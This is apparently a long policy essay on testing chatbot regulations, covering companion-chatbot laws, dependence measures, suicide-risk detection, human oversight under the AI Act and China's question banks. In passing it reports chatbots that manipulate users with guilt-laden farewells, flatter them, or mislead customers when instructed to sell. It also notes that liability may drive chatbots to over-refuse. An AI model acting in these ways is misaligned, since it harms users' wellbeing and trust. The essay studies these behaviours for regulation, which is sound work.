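| Evidence-based methods | California, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon: recognise suicidal thoughts | Studies of the detection method | How strong the evidence must be |
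| Clinical best practices | Connecticut and Oregon: help users who keep mentioning suicide | Clinicians' opinions of the responses | Which practices suit a chatbot |

Timed notices are easy to test, and the states differ mainly on the interval. California and Oregon require a reminder at least every three hours for minors, while Hawaii requires one every hour. In all three states, the reminders tell users that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An operator can comply without knowing whether the reminders make anyone less attached to the chatbot.

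"Reasonable measures" leaves more room for argument, but Oregon applies the phrase to specific behaviour. When a minor wants to end a conversation, for example, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment. If testers said goodbye 1,000 times and got two such messages, an Oregon operator could still be in compliance, provided it had tested its chatbot and installed sensible filters. Hawaii's law is stricter because it prohibits operators from allowing outputs that discourage a minor from leaving, without limiting the duty to reasonable measures.

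Connecticut considered a much stricter test. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) quotes a version of the bill that banned companion chatbots for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that they were "capable of" certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or putting validation of a user's beliefs above accuracy. No amount of testing could prove that a chatbot was incapable of such behaviour, since even one bad reply in 100,000 attempts would show that it was capable. DLA Piper expected the provision to work as a ban on chatbots for under-18s. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a similar bill in 2025 because it might have had that effect.

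Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the version that became law, does not contain the capability test, although Tobey and colleagues still attribute it to the state. The act instead requires operators to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of harmful behaviours. Operators can meet this requirement, but how much it demands depends on the industry's own practices. If every company tests its chatbot poorly, a company that does the same could claim to comply.

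### Whose emotional dependence?

The laws use "emotional dependence" in two senses. Oregon's law refers to statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", such as a chatbot's claim that it cannot bear to be alone. Connecticut's refers to output designed to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence by such user". An examiner can find simulated dependence in a transcript, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that never makes such statements.

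The word "inappropriate" adds another difficulty because it implies that some dependence is acceptable. As Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out, Connecticut does not define the term or specify where harmless interactions end. The Act does help by listing techniques, including excessive praise, encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, and suggesting that the child must buy something to maintain the relationship. It prohibits these techniques when they are intended to prolong the interaction, so an enforcer may also need evidence of the operator's intent.

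Colorado seems to be moving from one sense of "emotional dependence" to the other. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) describes the state's Chatbot Safety Act as protecting teenagers from "simulated emotional dependence". The department's proposed rules, as summarised in MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, would require safeguards against "fostering emotional dependence or isolation", which concerns the teenager's state of mind. The rules would also let minors control whether a chatbot keeps information from earlier conversations. They are most exact about the disclaimer, which would have to stay visible throughout a conversation and be at least as large as the other on-screen text. MultiState mentions no comparably exact measure for dependence. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a public hearing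 for 26 October.

China has tried to regulate users' dependence more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. It also prohibited providers from designing their services to make users dependent or to replace social contact.

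But the draft did not specify how much dependence was too much. Its closest thing to a threshold was a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Usage time is easy to record but is a poor measure of dependence. Someone may practise Spanish with a chatbot for three hours and forget about it the next day, while someone who uses one for only ten minutes may be unable to get through the evening without its reassurance.

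### Measuring dependence with questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure dependence by asking people about it. Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, did so in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to nine groups. A third typed, a third talked to a neutral voice and a third talked to a more expressive one. Within each third, some had personal conversations, some discussed impersonal topics and some talked about whatever they liked.

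Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The researchers adapted the dependence scale from one that measures dependence on another person.

The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to go with less dependence than open-ended ones. Impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users. Laws that concentrate on emotional talk could miss this kind of dependence, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice on every small decision may become dependent without ever discussing feelings.

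Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. That doesn't prove heavy use caused these problems, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk longer. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one, since every group used one.

A regulator could use the same questionnaires to compare two versions of a chatbot, as in the proposed test of the savings app. After a month, adults' average dependence score might be 1.8 out of 5 with a version that sends emotional messages when they leave, and 1.5 with one that says only "Goodbye". Someone would still have to decide whether a difference of 0.3 points was a breach, because the questionnaires have no natural threshold at which dependence becomes "inappropriate". Most of the legal duties protect minors, but ethics committees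 would be reluctant to let researchers assign children to the version they expected to be harmful.

Companies also look for signs of dependence in conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. This method covers far more people than a trial and needs no questionnaires, but it misses attached users who never say so. It also depends on the company's own definition of attachment.

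### New York's list of forbidden features

New York avoids having to measure dependence by banning design features that might cause it. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not provide to under-18s from January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The governor signed the law on 28 October, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026).

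Some of the features are much easier to test for than others.

| Forbidden feature | Possible test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Using personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Mention an illness, return the next day and ask a related question | The Act does not define a session |
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | Ask it about its feelings in 200 ways | Playing Hamlet for a school exercise may count |
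| Encouraging secrecy or isolation | Play a child who has quarrelled with her parents | Hints may be indirect |
| Unsolicited questions or content about the user's emotions | Compare each reply with what the user asked | Ordinary kindness may count |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Have people or an AI judge rate the replies | Praise can be deserved |

The test for the memory feature needs almost no judgement, but the rule is not sensible in every case. Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. Read literally, the rule bars the chatbot from using what it knows to warn her. Few people would defend flattery, but it is harder to identify. The Forum's other example, "I'm proud of you for telling me that", could be either encouragement or flattery.

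There is some evidence that listed features can affect behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined what popular companion apps wrote when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints of something the user would miss. In experiments with adults, manipulative farewells made people stay and exchange up to 14 times as many messages. An inspector could repeat the first part of this study with a script and a few test accounts. However, staying longer after one goodbye is not dependence, and participants may have stayed because they were curious or annoyed.

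The New York list applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and the Act doesn't expressly require a pattern. If a chatbot sent a million replies a day to minors in New York and flattered them in 1 of every 100,000, it would produce ten forbidden replies a day. If a court counted each one as a violation, the daily penalty could reach $250,000. Brinsa notes that it is unclear whether one unexpected output is enough for liability. The Act's test for deceptive outputs is also unusually protective because it includes "credulous and unthinking minors", whereas the FTC asks how a reasonable member of the targeted group would respond.

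Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, supports the list as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children. The state's attorney general helped write the bill. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objects that poorer students who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose most if companies withdrew their products. It also argues that the bill's age standards conflict. The duties protect users the operator actually knows to be minors, yet the operator must check everyone's age before offering the forbidden features.

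The worry about tutoring has some basis, because New York, unlike Connecticut and Oregon, does not exempt educational tools. But its law forbids only certain features, such as claiming to have feelings, and a tutor can explain fractions without them. The law will probably also restrict adults, who will get the children's version until they verify their age.

### What lists and open duties each miss

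California's 2026 law on children's safety, SB 1119, takes a different approach from New York's. The California State Senate describes a duty to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including excessive flattery and manipulation that tends to "foster reliance". Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* confirms that the enacted law requires documented risk assessments and default settings that only a parent can change. Under the June version of the bill, which CalMatters summarises, operators would assess each new or substantially modified chatbot from July 2027 and report the results of any tests for each harm. The law also requires independent audits. The California Legislature had included audits in a mid-2025 version of SB 243 but dropped them before the governor signed that bill.

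Four cases show how a list like New York's differs from a duty to take reasonable measures against fostering reliance.

| Case | New York's list | Duty of reasonable measures |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot begs a child to stay, once in 100,000 conversations | Possibly a breach | Probably compliant, if the operator tests and filters well |
| It remembers a child's allergy and warns her the next day | Forbidden on a literal reading | Allowed |
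| It awards points at unpredictable times | Not listed | A breach if the operator ignores the effect on reliance |
| It ends every evening's story on a cliffhanger | Not listed | A breach if the operator ignores the effect on reliance |

New York's list surprisingly omits reward points, which Hawaii and Oregon explicitly restrict. The state's attorney general can add features to the list, but only if they simulate companionship or deceive minors, and a points system may do neither. An open-ended duty can cover new techniques of this kind as soon as they appear. However, operators may choose different tests for "reliance", and a similar problem arises with safety cases for vehicles.

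Connecticut combines the methods by listing eight manipulative techniques and adding "any similar form" of inappropriate dependence. The list gives inspectors concrete examples, and the catch-all leaves less room for evasion. Officials must still interpret the catch-all, but deciding whether a new technique resembles the eight listed is easier than working from the word "dependence" alone.

### How clinicians judge a chatbot's response to suicide risk

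A list of forbidden outputs is less useful when a user mentions suicide, because the chatbot also has to recognise the risk and respond well. Researchers usually ask clinicians to judge both.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND tested how chatbots respond to single questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions, from very low to very high risk, by how dangerous a direct answer might be. The researchers then asked each of three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, every question 100 times and collected 9,000 responses.

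ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk, such as those about statistics, and never directly answered those with very high risk. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between. These models are now old, but the method is still useful because researchers can reuse the clinicians' risk ratings to test any chatbot. The method does not measure whether a refusal was kind or a direct answer was helpful, and real users seldom ask just one isolated question.

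More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations, and some of them judged whole responses, comparing over 1,800 from different models. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on how often they approved of a response. If each clinician had approved half the responses, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each had approved 80 per cent, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. Like MASK scores, such ratings are better suited to comparing models than to punishing an operator over one response.

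### Why most alerts can be false

Detection has a statistical problem that would remain even if clinicians agreed perfectly. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a service with a million users, that would be 1,500 people a week. Suppose a detector recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

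- correct alerts: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- false alerts: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- share of alerts that are false: 9,985 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 88%

The detector also misses 150 people at risk. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of people who are not at risk, false alerts would fall to about 1,000, or 43 per cent of all alerts. An operator could reach that rate by setting the detector to require stronger evidence before it flags someone, but it would then probably miss more people who need help.

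Whether 88 per cent is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Showing a crisis line's number to 10,000 people who don't need it takes a few seconds of most people's time, but the same error rate would be intolerable if the operator sent the police. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018) warned, in a discussion of suicide predictions by social media companies, that nobody knew how often police or welfare checks led to involuntary hospitalisation. The California, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon laws require referrals to crisis services and don't mention sending the police, so many false alerts are tolerable under them.

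The same arithmetic makes the operators' annual reports hard to interpret. From July 2027, California requires each operator to report its number of crisis referrals. The service in the example would make over 11,000 referrals in a week, although only 1,350 of the people referred were at risk. A rise the following year could mean that more users were in distress or that the operator had made its detector more sensitive.

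### Can a detection method be "evidence-based"?

The four laws that use "evidence-based methods" do not define the phrase, and they apply it to different tasks. Oregon requires operators to detect suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent". Connecticut requires them to detect expressions "clearly indicating" a risk, which may exclude vague ones. California's law refers to measuring suicidal ideation, and Hawaii's refers to measuring both suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm.

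Hanson argues in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that operators cannot know what would satisfy such a duty. She knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict an individual's intent to self-harm outside strict clinical settings. Language models can recognise explicit statements about suicide but do not consistently recognise passive ones. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

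*Evaluating LLMs for Suicide Risk Detection* cites research by Holley and colleagues (2025) in which GPT models had mixed results in identifying imminent risk in invented psychiatric cases. To detect risk, operators must also analyse intimate conversations and infer users' mental health, which Hanson says may conflict with privacy laws in states such as Washington.

Her complaint is strongest against Hawaii, because measuring a person's risk of self-harm comes close to predicting what that person will do. It is weaker against Connecticut and Oregon, because they require operators to recognise what a user has expressed. Clinicians can label a sample of messages to check how often a detector gets this right.

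A method can be evidence-based even if it is imperfect. Cancer screening tests miss some cancers, but doctors use them because studies have measured how many they miss and how many healthy people they wrongly flag. An operator could produce similar evidence by testing its detector on several thousand messages labelled by clinicians, including indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts, and repeating the test whenever it changed the model. Regulators could then ask for the detection rates for explicit and indirect statements and the rate of false alerts. They could set a minimum detection rate for explicit statements now and wait for better research before setting one for indirect statements.

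None of the four laws requires operators to publish these error rates. California, Connecticut and Oregon require them to publish their protocols, so a company could describe its method in detail without revealing how often it fails. Requiring operators to disclose the rates would be a modest addition and would remove much of the uncertainty Hanson describes. It wouldn't resolve the conflict with privacy, although an operator can delete most of the data once it has shown a referral. Hanson suggests human reviewers for cases that models might miss, and clearer safe harbours for operators.

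Liability could also make companies too cautious. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that companies will avoid developing anything that might expose them to lawsuits when some users inevitably harm themselves. Social media companies have already responded to regulatory pressure by restricting discussions of suicide, which can push people towards places with less support. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of death would identify most people at risk, but it would leave them without support.

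An earlier draft of Oregon's law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *SB 1546*, required a chatbot to keep repeating the crisis line's details until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. An inspector could have tested this in minutes. The final law doesn't specify anything the chatbot must repeat. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, it requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to design further help.

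Research suggests that the vaguer wording was the better choice. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 American therapists and trainees assessed the open-source model OLMo-2-32b using written criteria that clinicians had created and validated. As users sent more signals of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is contrary to clinical best practice. A chatbot could have had the same fault and still complied fully with Oregon's draft rule. Clinicians have to read whole conversations to find this fault, which takes far longer than checking for a phone number, but operators can at least learn from written criteria what the clinicians will look for.

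## "Understanding its impact": can a system, its maker or its overseer be shown to understand?

The laws on suicide risk require a chatbot's operator to recognise what a user has expressed. A requirement that an AI system "must understand its impact" would go further, because it also concerns what happens to the user afterwards. It could be read as applying to the system, its maker or the person who supervises it.

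None of the laws described so far requires the system itself to understand anything. UN Regulation No. 157 comes closest by requiring automated vehicles to "demonstrate anticipatory behaviour", but a vehicle only has to act as if it had foreseen something. The AI Act's rules on continuous risk management and California's rules on documenting risk assessments instead require companies to find out how their products might harm people.

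The AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to "properly understand" the systems' relevant capacities and limitations (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy of the text as amended to July 2026). The provider has to make understanding possible, so it would not necessarily be in breach if one overseer ignored good training.

### A behavioural definition for the system

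If a law did require a system to understand its impact, the drafter could define understanding by two kinds of behaviour:

1. The system predicts how its actions will affect people.
2. It acts differently when it predicts a bad effect.

Prediction alone is not enough, since a good swindler also predicts people's reactions well.

Suppose the savings app's chatbot can describe its risky fund in four ways. For each description, testers ask the chatbot to forecast the probability that a reader will wrongly conclude the fund cannot lose money. They then show each description to 100 customers and ask them whether it can.

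| Description of the fund | Forecast share misled | Observed share misled | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent risk warning | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Warning in the last line | 30% | 20% | 0.17 |
| Past gains only | 60% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Past gains and the word "secure" | 80% | 70% | 0.22 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a misled reader and 0 for anyone else. Lower is better. For the third description it is

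0.4 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.28

The chatbot's average score is 0.19. A forecaster who knew only that 35 per cent of all readers were misled, and gave that figure every time, would score 0.228. One who knew the exact rate for each description would still score 0.175, because they could not tell which readers would be misled. The chatbot achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement over the simple forecast.

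A regulator should set the pass mark relative to such a baseline rather than copy it from another test. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events. Expert forecasters scored 0.096, the general public about 0.121, and leading models from 2024 between 0.122 and 0.136. If a regulator adopted 0.12 as the limit for the savings app, even a forecaster who knew all four rates would fail.

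To test the second part of the definition, the testers let the chatbot choose between two descriptions in 200 conversations under each set of instructions. It might choose the description it predicted would mislead fewer people 190 times under neutral instructions, but only 110 times when instructed to sell the fund. Such a chatbot predicts the harm but often causes it anyway. In the MASK honesty test, testers similarly elicit a belief before they apply pressure.

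Each part also makes the other harder to manipulate. A chatbot that forecast zero for every description would never predict a bad effect, so it could never be caught ignoring its own prediction of one. But its Brier score would be 0.35, much worse than the baseline.

### Puzzles about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. Psychologists often test it in children with a false-belief task. The child watches someone put an object in one place, then sees the object moved while that person is away. A child who understands the person's false belief will expect them to look in the original place.

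Language models did well on such tasks early on. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kosinski that used 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In another set of tests from 2024, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and understood irony and other non-literal language better than they did.

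Small changes to the puzzles could make the models fail. In one classic version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. The review reports many cases in which GPT-3.5 solved the original puzzle but did not recognise that the person's belief had changed. In a similar example from *Brain in a Vat* (2023), ChatGPT correctly predicted where a woman would look for a ring that someone had moved in her absence, but failed when she had stayed in the room.

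These models are old, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones, but the lesson for test design is more lasting. A system that always names the original hiding place would score 100 per cent on a set of false-belief puzzles. It would score 50 per cent if half the puzzles were changed so that the person knew the object had been moved, and zero if it had to solve both versions of a puzzle to get a point.

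Even a perfect score would not prove that a chatbot can predict how its own replies affect people. Research on forecasting experimental results is more relevant to that question.

### How well models predict experiments on people

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in the United States. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative Americans would answer each version of the survey material, then compared the simulated answers across versions to estimate 469 effects. The estimates were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between the estimated and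 real effects. Correlations stayed high for experiments published after the model's training data ended, so memorised results cannot fully explain the model's accuracy.

GPT-4 was better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its estimates were about twice the real effects. Such overestimates matter less to a developer choosing the less misleading of two replies than to a regulator enforcing a numerical limit. Under a limit of 15 misled readers in every 100, a reply that actually misled 10 would wrongly fail if GPT-4 estimated 20.

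Survey answers are also easier to predict than some other behaviour. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 experiments in real-world settings with 78 per cent accuracy. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, where a regulator would particularly want reliable predictions.

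*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports larger problems, using an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small, older models simulated individual answers about as accurately as simple regressions fitted to human data. But they missed the messages' true effects by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Giving the models examples from similar respondents made the simulated answers more realistic, but made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons.

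The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was only 0.11. In one model's simulated answers it was 0.39, which suggests that the model partly inferred people's actions from their opinions. A chatbot with this fault might correctly predict that a message would frighten a customer but wrongly predict whether she would move her savings. A developer should therefore check forecasts against measured effects on real people, especially if the legal duty concerns behaviour.

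### Is prediction the same as understanding?

Bickley argues that a model may forecast reactions by matching patterns in text without understanding what causes them, and that a plausible explanation can make the model's users think they understand more than they do.

A regulator can largely accept this argument and still use the behavioural definition. The duty is meant to protect people, and a system that reliably predicts harm and avoids it does that, whatever happens inside it. The difference between pattern-matching and insight matters when circumstances change. A model that has only learned how customers respond to familiar sales messages may fail when the product or the public is new, much as GPT-3.5 failed when the bag became transparent. The regulator should therefore include unfamiliar products and groups in the test, and require a new test when the chatbot is put to a different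 use.

The regulator also has to check what the system does with its predictions. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. Better prediction would make that model more dangerous unless its behavior also improved.

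### ImpactBench and the choice of bad effects

Someone still has to decide which effects count as bad. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used experts to help make that choice. After a two-day workshop, the researchers invited specialists and organisations to propose behaviours to test. Contributors had to justify each proposal with published evidence and supply examples of the behaviour. The researchers also adapted criteria from existing benchmarks. A language model drafted the final criteria, and experts on the team revised, merged or removed them.

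The October 2026 version has 809 criteria. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as expressing love for the user. Each criterion has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six exchanges and tried to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations.

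The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They differed much more in avoiding harm than in helping, with avoidance rates from 68.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 29.8 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Results were worst for learning, where the models avoided harmful behaviour in 16.3 per cent of conversations. In one case, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

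The models did slightly better overall with simulated teenagers than with adults, but not on every criterion. With teenagers, the models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone, and 10 points more likely to claim personal thoughts or feelings about the user.

Because the simulated users were trying to cause failures, these percentages do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Some criteria may also be too strict. On one group of seven criteria, about intruding on a user's planning, all ten models failed every conversation, 420 in total. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the criteria and judgements before they blame the models.

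As a check on the scores, the AI judge assessed 240 conversations three times each and reached the same verdict every time in 82.5 per cent of them. A panel of 19 outside experts then reviewed 18 of the 809 criteria. For four of these, several experts judged the same conversations, and their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was lowest on whether the model had supported a student's learning step by step.

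The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of cases, a kappa of 0.67. This figure appears to come from the four criteria with overlapping reviews, which would mean only 36 conversations. If so, the true rate could plausibly lie between 68 and 92 per cent. The experts considered the test conversations adequate in only 20 of 33 assessments. The models used as the judge and the simulated user are also among the ten tested, and an AI judge may favour answers that resemble its own. A regulator that used ImpactBench should at least repeat the scoring with an unrelated judge.

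ImpactBench measures a model's conduct, so it can supply evidence for the second part of the behavioural definition, but it doesn't test forecasting or measure what happens to people. Six exchanges with a simulated student cannot show whether a real one learns less over a school year. Dependence may take weeks or months to develop, which is why trials of chatbot dependence follow real users. To find out whether the criteria predict such outcomes, researchers could give some students a chatbot that scores high for supporting learning and others one that scores low, then compare the two groups' exam results at the end of term.

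### Testing what a company understands

A company's risk assessment may list possible harms, but the list shows only that someone thought of them. A regulator could instead ask for forecasts that could prove wrong. Before launching a new version of its chatbot, a company might predict that it will encourage secrecy from family members in 2 of every 10,000 conversations with teenagers. If monitoring finds 9, the company understood its product poorly. The company could still satisfy the second part of the behavioural definition by promptly correcting the new version or withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

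### Testing what overseers understand

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be able to do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check for these abilities. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and intervene. The table applies both methods to the five abilities.

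| Overseers must be able to | What a checklist can confirm | What an experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations | They received training | Whether they notice faults |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | They received a warning | How often they accept wrong outputs |
| Interpret outputs correctly | Explanations are available | Whether they can say what an output means |
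| Disregard or override outputs | They have the authority | How often they override wrong and correct outputs |
| Stop the system | A stop button works | Whether they press it in time |

The checklist is enough for the button, but understanding and awareness are states of mind, and a training certificate is weak evidence of either. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into more detailed questions about hiring tools, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking. An employer could answer yes to both even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

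Companies have also lacked an official threshold. The European standard that covers human oversight was still under development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre shows that satisfying a checklist can fall far short of the result lawmakers want. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some had advice from a tool that ignored gender and nationality, and others from a tool that used both and strongly favoured men.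 The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had, warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected its advice.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their employer could still have marked the awareness and explanation requirements as met on a checklist. The fair tool reduced gender bias, so changing the system worked better than warning the people who supervised it.

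Blind trust may not be the main reason. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and some may have thought the discriminatory tool would help them pick better ones. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, which an employer could easily provide.

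Overseers also have biases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that over-reliance on AI is the only psychological bias the Act names. In the experiment, German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some participants overrode the fair tool to suit such preferences. They would have scored well on a test that counted every override as careful oversight.

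The tools in that experiment were simple statistical models, and discrimination is not the same as a factual error. But people also miss errors in language models' output, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

An auditor could test an overseer in a particular workplace by hiding known errors among her normal cases. Suppose she reviews 500 recommendations, 25 of them wrong, and overrides 15 of the wrong ones and 19 of the correct ones. She has caught 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overridden 4 per cent of the correct recommendations. The auditor needs both figures, because someone who overrode everything would catch every error.

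With only 25 errors, the margin of error on the 60 per cent is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 370 errors, which at the same error rate means checking 7,400 cases. At two minutes a case, that is almost 250 hours. A large bank could spread this across its staff, but a small firm probably could not, so regulators might accept pooled results from firms that use the same tool in the same way.

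A single test could also make overseers look more attentive than they usually are, because attention declines over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when the workload is heavy. People who only watch for exceptions gradually become less vigilant. Planting a few errors every week would detect this decline better than one long test a year.

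AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are even harder to oversee because nobody can approve each step. Overseers need a record of what the agent did and alerts that distinguish harmful actions from merely unusual ones. An auditor could test overseers by inserting one harmful action into a long record and measuring how long they take to find it.

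## Political values as a requirement: China's question banks and the US "truth-seeking" rule

An examiner can test whether a chatbot understands its impact by comparing its forecasts with what people later do, but no later event can show whether an answer upholds a country's political values or treats two parties fairly. China and the United States have still imposed requirements of this second kind, China on AI services offered to the public and the US on language models sold to federal agencies. China's rules include numerical requirements, while the US mainly asks for documents.

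### From socialist values to 31 risks

Generative AI services in China must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Nobody could measure how well a chatbot upholds a value such as harmony, so TC260, a national standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), which specifies what a chatbot's answers must not contain. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the document sets the criteria for the security assessment required by China's interim rules on generative AI.

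A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same 31 risks.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation |
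| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

Many of these risks would appear in any large developer's rules, but the political ones are different, and some are hardly clearer than the values they replace. A company still has to decide whether an answer about a polluted river harms the national image, and one of the eight political risks is "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations".

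### The question banks and pass marks

The company, or an agency it hires, builds its own test materials. They include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of questions, at least two of which it must update monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions that might provoke any of the 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse;
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse.

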